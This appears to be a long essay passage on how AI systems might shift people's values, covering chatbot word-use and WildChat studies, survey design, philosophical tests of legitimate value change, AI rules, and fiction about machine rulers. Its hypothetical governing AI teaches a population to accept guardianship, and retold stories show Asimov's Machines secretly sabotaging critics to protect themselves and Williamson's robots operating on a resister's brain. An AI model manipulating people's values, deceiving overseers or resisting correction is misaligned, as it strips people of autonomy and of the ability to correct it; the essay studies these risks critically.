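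When a product reaches everyone at once, researchers can look for a break in a trend at its release date. Yakura and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, using transcripts they made of 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve". For each of these words, the researchers built a comparison from a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before the release.

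In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above the comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, while in sports podcasts it was 7 per cent below. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose. When the researchers repeated the test with false, earlier release dates, the effect disappeared. One weakness is that ChatGPT may also have influenced the comparison words.

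The rise of "delve" did not last. By the end of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15 per cent below the comparison, after people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer models had stopped overusing it. People could avoid the word because it had been pointed out to them, but they would find it much harder to notice that they had started to care slightly more about calm.

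### What a year of chatbot conversations shows

The most direct attempt to find value change in real chatbot use is in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues. Their formal model predicts that people and an AI that learn from each other can become confident of something false. They expected people's ideas to become less varied as an early sign of this, and looked for that loss in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave free access to OpenAI's GPT models.

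The data cover 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year from April 2023. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. A language model listed the concepts in each remaining conversation, about 5.4 million in all. The researchers arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. Another model picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

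Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts from what users wrote and finds the smallest group in the concept tree that contains both. It divides the size of the whole tree by the size of that group, averages the result over all pairs, and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

D = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ group size) ÷ log(tree size)

In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if no pair shares a group smaller than the whole tree, 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared group has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are the same. But the score would also be about 0.5 if one pair in 1,000 were identical and every other pair shared only the whole tree. If one topic became popular, the score could therefore fall sharply while most conversations remained as varied as before.

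Qiu and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which was that diversity would fall over time. The diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. The diversity of all concepts fell for both models.

They also predicted that the trend would turn downwards whenever the website switched to a newer model version, trained on more recent human data. They fitted one curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after, and tested whether the slope changed abruptly. Most other influences change smoothly, so an abrupt change is evidence that the new version caused it. The trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had enough data.

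The downturns after GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 held up well under five other ways of measuring or filtering the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of the six results were significant, and one pointed towards more diversity (p = 0.06).

Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for each person's identity, language and other characteristics. All six measures fell as a user went through more version changes, but only two of the declines were significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035), and neither would be significant at the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that corrects for six tests. Among less active users, diversity tended to rise with use, perhaps because those who found the chatbot unhelpful had stopped using it.

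Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops happened. Each new version may have attracted different people. They describe WildChat as free of self-selection, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that it contains far too many expert users to represent the public. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a separate chatbot, in 2024. Individuals changed little, while changes across the whole population were about three times larger because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Following individuals helps avoid mistaking a change in who uses a chatbot for a change in its users, but Qiu and colleagues could do so for their main measure with only 181 people.

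People may also adapt to a new tool without changing their values. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied how WildChat users phrased their requests. Most people settled into habits within a few sessions, but began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Someone might also stop asking an AI about religion because a new version gives dull answers, but keep discussing it at church.

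*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) did not find the same narrowing in 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Their vocabulary became more varied, and the one sign of convergence was that papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than papers from the decade before.

Researchers looking for a value error would have to measure which way people's values had moved and compare that with the AI's leanings. Even a proven loss of diversity would not show that people were adopting the AI's values. And if an AI moved everyone's opinions the same distance in the same direction, the opinions would remain as varied as before.

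### How many people it takes

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of that size. Detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, a shift of 0.05 about 6,300, and a shift of 0.01 about 157,000.

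A shift of 0.05 would move the median person only to the 52nd percentile of the old distribution, but it would cut the number of strong objectors, as defined earlier, by about 11 per cent. A national survey of 1,200 people, repeated once, would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.11 or more.

The number of people needed rises if the researchers compare towns, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. If they survey 100 people in each town, and 2 per cent of the variation in answers is between towns, they need about three times as many people, or nearly 19,000 in each group. Interviewing the same people before and after reduces the number. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 2,500 people in each group are enough.

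### When nobody is unexposed

A governing AI would reach everyone through the schools and the news, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Keeping some people away from it would only partly solve the problem, because they would still talk to everyone else. Suppose the AI shifts its users' values by 0.05 standard deviations and shifts the people they talk to by half as much. The measured difference would be 0.025, half the true effect, and detecting it would take about 25,000 people in each group. If the influence spread completely, both groups would shift equally and the AI would appear to have no effect.

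Yakura and colleagues illustrated this kind of spread with a simulation in which one speaker never changes its choice of word. When that speaker was connected to many others, its word reached far more people, including people who had never heard from it directly, than when it held an ordinary position in the network.

### Substitutes for an unexposed group

**Measurements from before deployment.** A survey taken before the AI arrived could show how far values had moved since. For today's chatbots, such records already exist. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart for the years just before and around ChatGPT's release. According to Boukes's *World Value Survey*, the Dutch survey includes a panel that lets researchers compare the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. They could check whether those people's values changed faster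 after 2020 than before. But the later period also includes most of the coronavirus pandemic, so faster change would not prove that AI was the cause.

Once an AI's rulers or engineers know which questions measure its influence, schools can teach pupils to give reassuring answers. Before deployment, researchers could ask the public 300 questions, seal the questions and answers, and reuse a different 30 every five years for 50 years. They should also record what people said their answers meant, so that later researchers could tell whether the meaning of a word like "democracy" had changed.

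**Volunteers who abstain.** People who choose to avoid an AI probably differ from its users already. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, the most active users behaved differently from the start, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes in individuals over time. Researchers comparing users with abstainers could easily mistake such differences for the AI's influence. A better study would recruit people willing to abstain and choose by lottery which of them do. The abstainers would still hear from people who use the AI, and children could hardly abstain from a national school system.

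**Forecasts registered in advance.** Before deployment, several teams could publish predictions of how each survey answer would change over 20 years without the AI. This would provide a comparison without the AI's influence that nobody could adjust afterwards. Such forecasts are more feasible because adults' views change slowly, and people who are 30 today will mostly hold similar views at 50. But a forecaster who assumed this in 2006 would have missed the change in adults' views on gay marriage. A shift of 0.05 moves a yes-or-no answer by only about two percentage points, and 20-year forecasts are unlikely to be that accurate. This method could therefore detect only a large effect, or a small one that accumulated over time.

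Yakura and colleagues' study of words suggests another method. They measured the strength of ChatGPT's preference for each word and found that use of the words it preferred most rose most. Before deploying a governing AI, researchers could give it and the public the same value questionnaire and publish its answers. If people's values later moved towards the AI's answers, and moved most on the questions where the two had differed most, that would be good evidence of its influence. The evidence would be weaker if the AI's answers reflected trends that were already under way.

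### Who could do the measuring

AI companies have the best data, and could randomly give users different versions of a chatbot, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. But the companies would be studying their own product. Outsiders could run smaller trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies before volunteers see them.

Researchers would also have to be careful about using AI to analyse the results. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a model made by the company whose chatbots they were studying, to decide which concepts were related to values. If a governing AI sorted the public's answers, its judgment of what counts as a value would determine what the researchers saw.

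The World Values Survey is a better model, because separate national teams run it and an association in Stockholm coordinates them, according to the EUI's *World Values Survey*. But much of the national teams' money comes from governments. The Dutch education ministry helps fund the Dutch survey, and the American team had to apply for a grant to take part in the latest round. In 2014, the General Social Survey stopped re-interviewing the same people, and a governing AI that controlled research budgets could end a survey in the same way without censoring any results. An endowment held abroad would help, as long as interviewers could still enter the country and people felt safe answering them.

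## Telling moral progress from induced drift

Surveys archived in another country might show that a people's values had moved a long way towards those of their governing AI, but not whether the change was for the worse. The AI may have talked them out of good values, or it may have helped them see something their grandparents had missed.

The abolition of slavery is the usual example of moral progress. In 1700 few people in Britain objected to slavery, and today almost everyone there thinks it is a terrible wrong. Suppose that another country has come to accept lifelong guardianship. Every child receives an AI guardian at birth, which decides where they live, what work they do, whom they marry and how they spend their money. Sixty years ago, 80 per cent of adults told pollsters that they would never accept this. The governing AI introduced it in stages, beginning with orphans and people in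 debt, while its schools taught the advantages. In a secret ballot, 94 per cent now approve.

Ines is 25 and has had a guardian all her life. She is healthy, likes her job and has never met anyone who went bankrupt. She thinks society used to leave people alone with decisions they weren't fit to make, and she sees that much as people elsewhere see child labour. Her grandmother Ruth was one of the 80 per cent. The law lets anyone dismiss their guardian, but hardly anyone does.

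### Why approval afterwards settles nothing

Ines and a modern opponent of slavery both approve of the change in values, and both judge it by the values it gave them. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls it "trivial" that values have moved towards modern values over time, because modern people are the ones judging. He quotes Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends standing along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees a line of light on the water running straight to their own feet.

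Approval is evidence of moral progress only if it is more likely after real progress than after the successful teaching of a mistake. An effective school system will produce approval in both cases, so the 94 per cent vote doesn't change the odds that the shift in values was progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as seeing the light.

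### Approval that the ruler produced

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argued that a state that claims authority over people owes each of them a justification, and that without one its rule is only successful domination. But a state can train people to accept its power, so he added the critical theory principle, which says that acceptance does not count if it was produced by the power it is supposed to justify. He thought that people who accept their own low place in a hierarchy of race or gender are an easy case for this principle.

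Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the fault as circular reasoning, in which a ruler justifies its power with beliefs that people hold only because of that power. Aytac's examples are state-owned media and compulsory schooling, which ultimately rests on force because the state can take children away from parents who refuse.

The AI's schools taught Ines to approve of guardianship, so by Williams's principle her vote does not count for or against it. Guardianship might still be a good idea, but its supporters would need other evidence. Support for abolition is better evidence, because the people who came to oppose slavery in the eighteenth century did so against the wishes of those who held power over slaves.

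Williams admitted that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief. Democracies also require children to attend schools that teach them to value elections. If all such teaching disqualifies a belief, most people's support for democracy doesn't count either. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, takes Williams to be asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. This test works for frightened people like Carla, the Flint employee who keeps quiet to protect her job, but it works badly for Ines, who is not afraid and would go on approving. Testing her approval would also require estimating what she would have valued without her schooling.

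Aytac thinks that the principle excludes too much. Citizens of an empire, for example, may accept the state because its power over outsiders is part of their identity. The state's power has produced their acceptance, but the state isn't coercing them. Aytac would therefore narrow the principle to cases of domination, and holds that domination should be traceable to rulers' intentions. The narrower version seems worse for a governing AI, because an AI with a small value error might teach a whole country to approve of it without intending to dominate anyone.

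### Asking the people who came before

If later approval is suspect, perhaps the people at the start should decide whether a change is progress. This works well for someone who asks a therapist to cure her fear of flying, since she wants the change before treatment as much as after. Guardianship fails this test because most of Ruth's generation rejected it.

A British sugar planter in 1780 would have rejected abolition, but the people he enslaved would not have, so the test's result depends on whom one asks. It gives a sensible result for slavery only if the enslaved have a say, and a larger one than the planters, since they had to live under the arrangement. Under guardianship everyone would have a guardian, so the 80 per cent who said no were not a small group defending a privilege.

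Small steps can also defeat the test. Suppose people will accept any change one step from what they already know, and guardianship is ten steps from full independence. Ruth's generation accepts guardians for orphans. The next voters, who grew up with that, accept them for debtors, and later voters accept them for everybody under 25. Each generation consents to its own step, but nobody agrees to the whole change. To avoid this, officials would have to describe the destination at the start, and they may not know it.

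### Who was steering

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, judges a value change by how it came about, not by who approves of it. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She gives the example of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for weeks until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned back.

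Ammann thinks Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system kept supplying videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system served its owner's commercial interests and may have exploited habits that are hard to break.

Ines's case is harder still. She can dismiss her guardian, an option Elsa lacked. But she never chose what her school taught her, and it taught her, among other things, not to want to use that option. No child chooses her first values, whether she is raised by an AI or by parents, and Ammann says her proposal still needs testing in parenting and education.

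Ammann's approach also rules out some good changes. Pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate, however good the result, because people would have no control over the process that changed them. She accepts this because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse changes.

### Reasons that work on outsiders

If good arguments changed people's minds, the same arguments should persuade people whose information the AI does not control. British abolitionists passed this test by persuading people through pamphlets, sermons and the testimony of former slaves, even though planters and slave traders had money and seats in Parliament.

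Researchers could try something similar with guardianship by giving readers abroad the AI's best arguments and the best replies to them. Suppose 20 per cent of these readers are open to guardianship before reading and 30 per cent afterwards. At home, support rose from at most 20 per cent to 94 per cent. The arguments would then account for roughly 10 points of the 74-point change at home, and schooling, habit and experience would have to account for the rest.

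That would be a bad sign, but good reasons sometimes fail to persuade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Foreigners who have never lived with a guardian may likewise not know something that Ines has learned from experience.

Bad reasons can also persuade people. Carlsmith considers a test that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever the message, as with a speaker who can convince anyone of anything. But this test would make people's love for their home town suspect, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. And a message can persuade because of its content and still seem manipulative. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that turns most altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will call it brainwashing, but after reading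 it will call it an insight. Showing the AI's case for guardianship to readers abroad would reveal whether it depends on censorship, but not whether it persuades the way that novel does.

### Whether separate groups agree

People who reached the same value without influencing one another would have some reason to trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the best modern candidate for such agreement, the spread of liberal and democratic values. Surveys suggest that as countries grow richer, their people become more secular and care more about self-expression. Even most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

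MacAskill and Moorhouse think the spread of liberal values is weak evidence that values will keep improving. Liberal values may have spread because of where the industrial revolution happened, and different values might have spread if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Or liberal societies may do better economically in a world of offices and factories, in which case the trend could end once human labour loses its economic value. Countries may also have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that values are converging, citing a study they had not vetted, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world moved apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

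Slavery is a strong reason not to trust a moral view just because separate groups agree on it. Societies on both sides of the Atlantic practiced slavery long before Columbus, so groups with no contact had made the same moral mistake, probably because it suited the powerful in each of them.

If five more countries adopted guardianship with AIs from the same few companies, they would not be the independent cases the test requires. In the American trial described earlier, chatbots from three companies moved people's values in nearly the same direction. Guardianship might also spread because it makes countries richer. We would learn more if similar countries without a governing AI considered guardianship for decades and kept rejecting it.

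### Whether people care about more beings

In a 2018 book, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell treat the extension of moral concern beyond one's own group as one of the most important forms of moral progress. The abolition of slavery is the obvious example. Researchers can check whether moral concern has widened in this way without asking whether anyone approves of the change, which is an advantage over the other tests.

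Guardianship could easily pass a test of how widely people care. Guardians look after rich and poor alike. Ines gives money to strangers abroad, worries about the suffering of animals and cares about far more beings than Ruth ever did. But she has lost her own claim to run her life, and counting the beings she cares about doesn't show that loss. She might even care about the governing AI and think that overruling it would be cruel.

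MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that groups that suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and people now slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain couldn't do it either, though MacAskill and Moorhouse say this arrangement might still be bad. If people stop minding a value error, they resemble those minds, and the process that helped to end slavery would not help them.

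### What people would want after reflection

The definition of a value error depends on what people would want if they were well informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, took that idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

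Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would see that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to harder questions and names three problems. "Spread" is uncertainty in predicting what someone would want, "muddle" is contradiction among their wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would weigh strength as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. As distance and spread grow, wishes for something to happen would lose force faster than warnings against it. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

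For guardianship, the result depends on where the extrapolation starts. A wiser version of Ruth might still want to run her own life, and a wiser version of Ines might still want a guardian. Yudkowsky would include all of humankind, so if the AI governed only one country, most of the people in the calculation would never have attended its schools. His caution about positive wishes also favours Ruth, because most of her generation rejected something that would bind their descendants.

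A ruler could abuse the idea by claiming that people's better selves agree with the ruler. Yudkowsky saw this danger among humans, and wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. He thought different precautions should apply to a superintelligent AI, which could kill Fred by obeying him.

Carlsmith's objections apply even to an honest ruler with unlimited computing power. He argues that people have a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings rather than a fixed list of aims that better information would reveal, so the method of idealising them partly creates the values it arrives at. Reading the same books or meeting the same people in a different order might lead someone to quite different values.

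A fully informed self might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He sees no clear way to decide whether the being is wiser than he is or has become an alien.

Someone also has to choose the method of reflection. If people's present wishes decide, people can't be mistaken about the method. If their idealised wishes decide, the choice is circular, like a group using the best voting system to choose its voting system. Ines would probably want to reflect with her guardian's advice and Ruth without it, and each method would probably endorse its own result. Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful, because many different idealised selves might agree on some things.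 A person may reasonably trust them more than her present self, but she has to decide how much authority to give them.

AI safety researchers also disagree about whether reflection is safe for real people. One critic of Wei Dai, whose fears about corrupted values were discussed earlier, called reflection unsafe and thought instinct was the better check. A grand theory might convince someone that killing a class of people will bring a golden age, while he still feels that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that instinct would be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations, for example if a player had to decide whether to switch off a computer game after finding that it had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed able to feel. Dai came to see reasoning and instinct as checks on each other.

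Another critic trusted the judgment of real people in a situation more than that of idealised people considering it from a safe distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding as an interrogation method, then underwent it and quickly changed his mind. Others replied that idealised people could also choose to have such experiences once they were ready. By the same reasoning, Ines should live without a guardian for a year before she judges, though someone who has never made a large decision might have a miserable year whichever way of life is better.

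Dai later asked whether people who start with somewhat wrong values tend to correct them. He doubted it, because their wishes about how to change can also be wrong. Many people avoid arguments against their own moral views, admire certainty, and, if they are powerful, prefer advisers who agree with them. One reply was that people probably would correct their values if they were careful enough. Dai did not expect them to be, and generously estimated that three people were studying the question full-time. A governing AI that valued calm too highly could make correction even less likely just by discouraging moral arguments.

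### Two meanings of "error"

Moral realists believe there are facts about what is valuable that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, and many of them hold that a person can be wrong about values only by the standards she would accept on reflection. The definition of a value error fits the anti-realist view more easily, because it compares the AI's aims with what people would want.

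The two views can disagree about the same AI. Suppose an AI governed Britain in 1700 and taught people to oppose slavery. If well-informed Britons would otherwise have gone on accepting slavery, the AI had a value error by definition, but a realist would say it was right. A realist could also say that an AI with no value error was acting on its people's moral mistakes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there is little hope of everyone agreeing in the end, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may strike most people as very strange, and they may not act on it even if they learn it. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best. What each test shows therefore depends on whether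 there are moral facts.

| Test | If there are moral facts | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ruler's power produce the approval? | If so, approval is poor evidence of the truth | If so, the ruler has still not justified itself |
| Would earlier people have agreed? | Weak, because they may have been mistaken | Decisive for them, but not for their successors |
| Could people steer or stop the change? | Useful, because it lets them correct mistakes | Strong, because it helps make the values their own |
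| Do the reasons persuade outsiders? | Strong, if outsiders can understand them | Exposes false facts and contradictions only |
| Do separate groups agree? | Potentially the best evidence | Suggests what people would have wanted without the AI |
| Do people care about more beings? | Works if wide concern is part of the truth | Reflects the tester's own values |
| Would people want it after reflection? | A way of looking for the answer | The answer itself, if reflection gives only one |

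In the table, Williams's principle fares better under realism than under anti-realism. People usually distrust a belief that power has planted because power doesn't track the truth, but Carlsmith notes that this reason is unavailable if there is no independent truth to track. Williams can avoid this problem because his demand that a state justify itself is political and does not depend on a theory of moral facts.

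The realist instead needs a reason to think that Ruth's values came from a more reliable source than Ines's. If Ines should distrust her love of guidance because schools instilled it, perhaps Ruth should distrust her love of independence because evolution or her own culture instilled that. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what it means for AI alignment if the evolutionary origins of our values give us reason to doubt them. One reason to trust Ruth's source more might be that nobody who shaped her values was relying on them to stay in power.

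### Rules already in force

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules on manipulation without settling how to tell moral progress from induced drift. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

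The ban would probably not protect Ines. Her teachers explained the advantages of guardianship openly, in ordinary lessons. To show that she would have decided differently without the AI, a court would have to estimate what she would have wanted. The judges, who might have guardians themselves, would also have to find significant harm in the life of a healthy woman with a job she likes.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules concentrate on hidden influence. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Anthropic treats influence that Claude would not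 be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

These are sensible rules for a chatbot, and the ban on selective emphasis would catch some slanted lessons. The disclosure rule would do less under a governing AI, because an AI that sincerely believed in guardianship would have nothing to hide. Ines's guardian could tell her that it hoped she would value guidance, and she would probably thank it.

A rule closer to Williams's principle would forbid a governing AI to teach anyone about its own authority and give that part of the syllabus to people outside its control. Pupils would then hear the case against guardians from someone who believed it. But the AI could still raise them to find decisions tiring, and they might then conclude on their own that they want a guardian.

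## Contented subjects of machine rulers in fiction

Novelists have written about people like Ines for more than a century. In most of their stories, a ruler keeps its subjects content, and somebody discovers what they have lost in exchange.

The best-known version, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), has human rulers. Ten World Controllers want stability above everything. They grow children in bottles, stunt some of them so that they will enjoy dull work, play them slogans in their sleep, and give adults a drug called soma for any discontent that remains. People feel little harm and think none of it wrong, so no one complains and nothing prompts a correction.

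The central scene of *Brave New World* is a conversation between Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers, and John, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico that the Controllers had left alone. Both men have read Shakespeare. Mond agrees that people have given up art, science and religion, but he thinks comfort was worth the loss. John replies that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy". He later hangs himself, and the society stays the same.

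Mond also cites as evidence an experiment in which the Controllers gave Cyprus to 22,000 members of the cleverest caste and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. The experiment is weak evidence of how people would live without the Controllers, because the Controllers had bred and conditioned every settler.

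### A smaller dose and an antidote

In Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer called UniComp decides where people live, what work they do and whom they marry. Monthly drug treatments keep them docile, and nobody lives past 62. The hero, Chip, has an independent-minded grandfather and meets people who know how to get a smaller dose. At first the idea of tricking the computer appals him, and Mises Wire quotes him scolding himself, "As if consent had anything to do with a treatment". The smaller dose lets him feel enough to object, and he escapes to Majorca, one of the islands where "incurables" live.

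When Chip breaks into UniComp to destroy it, he discovers that it makes no decisions on its own. According to Mal Warwick on Books, a small community of programmers lives there in luxury. Most of them, like Chip, came from the drugged population. Their leader is Wei, the founder of the system, whom everyone outside believes dead. An essay in Reactor explains that drugged people make poor programmers, so the programmers recruit people who escape and then attack UniComp. On the island, Chip could judge the system without the drugs' influence, but his escape still served its rulers.

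The islands also remove the people most likely to complain. Huxley's Mond sends his misfits to islands too. Emigration is normally a sign that something is wrong, but these rulers use it to get rid of the people who have noticed. Chip eventually blows up the computer with bombs that a later group of attackers brings.

The plot of Stanisław Lem's *The Futurological Congress* (1971) also depends on drugs. The space traveller Ijon Tichy takes refuge in a sewer when a riot breaks out and the authorities release hallucinogens. He seems to wake in 2039, in a world where everyone is rich. In an expensive restaurant, a professor hands him a vial to sniff. The carpets and palms vanish, and Tichy finds himself in a concrete bunker with a plate of grey-brown gruel. Drugs in the air have been hiding the squalor of a hugely overcrowded planet.

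Symington, one of the men in charge, is proud of keeping the population drugged. Culture.pl's *The Futurological Congress* quotes him: "We keep this civilisation narcotised, for otherwise it could not endure itself." His argument has some force if nobody can relieve the overcrowding. Then Tichy wakes up in the sewer, and Symington's world turns out to have been another hallucination.

The vial works because the drugs have changed what Tichy sees, not what he cares about. Such an antidote would help Anna in Flint, who has her facts wrong, but not Ben, whose values have changed. But Tichy sees a worse world each time he takes a stronger antidote, and he cannot tell from inside whether he has reached the real one.

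### Complaints to the Machine

A self-concealing value error does not require a ruler who knows what is being hidden, as Levin's and Lem's human rulers do. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), the oldest of these stories, comes closest to such an error. Its people live alone in underground rooms and get food, music and conversation by pressing buttons. A Central Committee announces changes but does not cause them, and in the whole world there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". So far as the Machine has an aim, it is to keep going. Officials kill any baby who looks likely to grow up strong, because they believe a strong person would be unhappy in a small room.

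In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti notices gasping sighs in her recorded music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it doesn't accept personal complaints. She asks through whom she should complain, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus answers, "Through us." It refuses to tell her whether others have complained. Her complaint goes nowhere, and she cannot learn how many people share it.

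In Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti comes to hear the sighs that interrupt her music as part of the melody, and other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Forster was describing a shifting baseline, a term Pauly introduced 86 years later. But people cannot get used to going without sleep, and they protest when the beds stop appearing. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A famous lecturer replies that it has treated everyone so well in the past that they should wait patiently. His audience applauds, deferring to the Machine because of its record.

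Vashti's son Kuno finds out much earlier. He paces a railway platform until he understands "near" and "far" again, trains his arms, and climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface, where he sees hills and grass. The Mending Apparatus drags him back. In the following years the authorities abolish the respirators people need to go outside. A few lecturers object, then find they can lecture on the sea just as well by combining other people's lectures. One of them warns his audience against first-hand ideas.

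In Forster's "The Machine Stops", everyone except Kuno realizes something is wrong only when the Machine breaks down and kills them. Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, reads the story as a call to reject social systems that do not adapt to ecological change. That fits the breakdown, but even a perfectly working Machine deprives people of touch, exercise and daylight. They can ignore these losses until the breakdown. If the Mending Apparatus had worked, Vashti would have gone on lecturing happily and people would still have thought Kuno was a crank.

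### One rule with two endings

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), four great robots called the Machines run the world economy under the First Law, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. War, famine and unemployment have ended, but the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, notices small mistakes. The steel industry has made 20,000 tons too much, and a canal is two months late. In the East, waste has risen from about 0.001 per cent of turnover to nearly 0.1 per cent, which the regional chief attributes to growth. A Machine replies to a question about the steel with "The matter admits of no explanation."

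Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, of sabotage and plans to outlaw it. The errors therefore first lead a human official to try to silence the ruler's critics. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately. She says they now protect humanity as a whole and think their own destruction would harm it, so they are easing their opponents out of important jobs. One opponent, the canal's engineer, had protested that the Machine first gave him a different answer, but nobody believed him. Calvin thinks the Machines keep quiet because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley says "How horrible!" and she answers "Perhaps how wonderful!"

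Jack Williamson had already given a similar rule a darker ending in "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947). His robots, the humanoids, exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* describes the story as a look at Asimov's robots from a different angle. The humanoids forbid anything dangerous, which comes to mean almost everything people enjoy doing. Underhill, who sells rival robots, dislikes them at first because they will ruin him. His lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented them and has watched them take over one planet after another.

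Sledge tries to stop the humanoids with a weapon he designed and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that he only imagined having invented them. Underhill rides home with a humanoid at the controls and assures it that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. Then he folds his hands, since there is nothing left for him to do. The humanoids would record both men as satisfied, although only Sledge is really content and Underhill is falsifying his preferences.

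### Banks's well-run utopia

The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy in the novels that Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes its origin as a loose federation of humanoid species that wanted independence from states and companies. Immensely capable AIs called Minds run it. Its people commonly live for about 400 years, do not have to work, and have glands that supply drugs on demand. They can vote on public questions and can leave, so much of the correction loop is intact. Banks meant the Culture as a good place to live.

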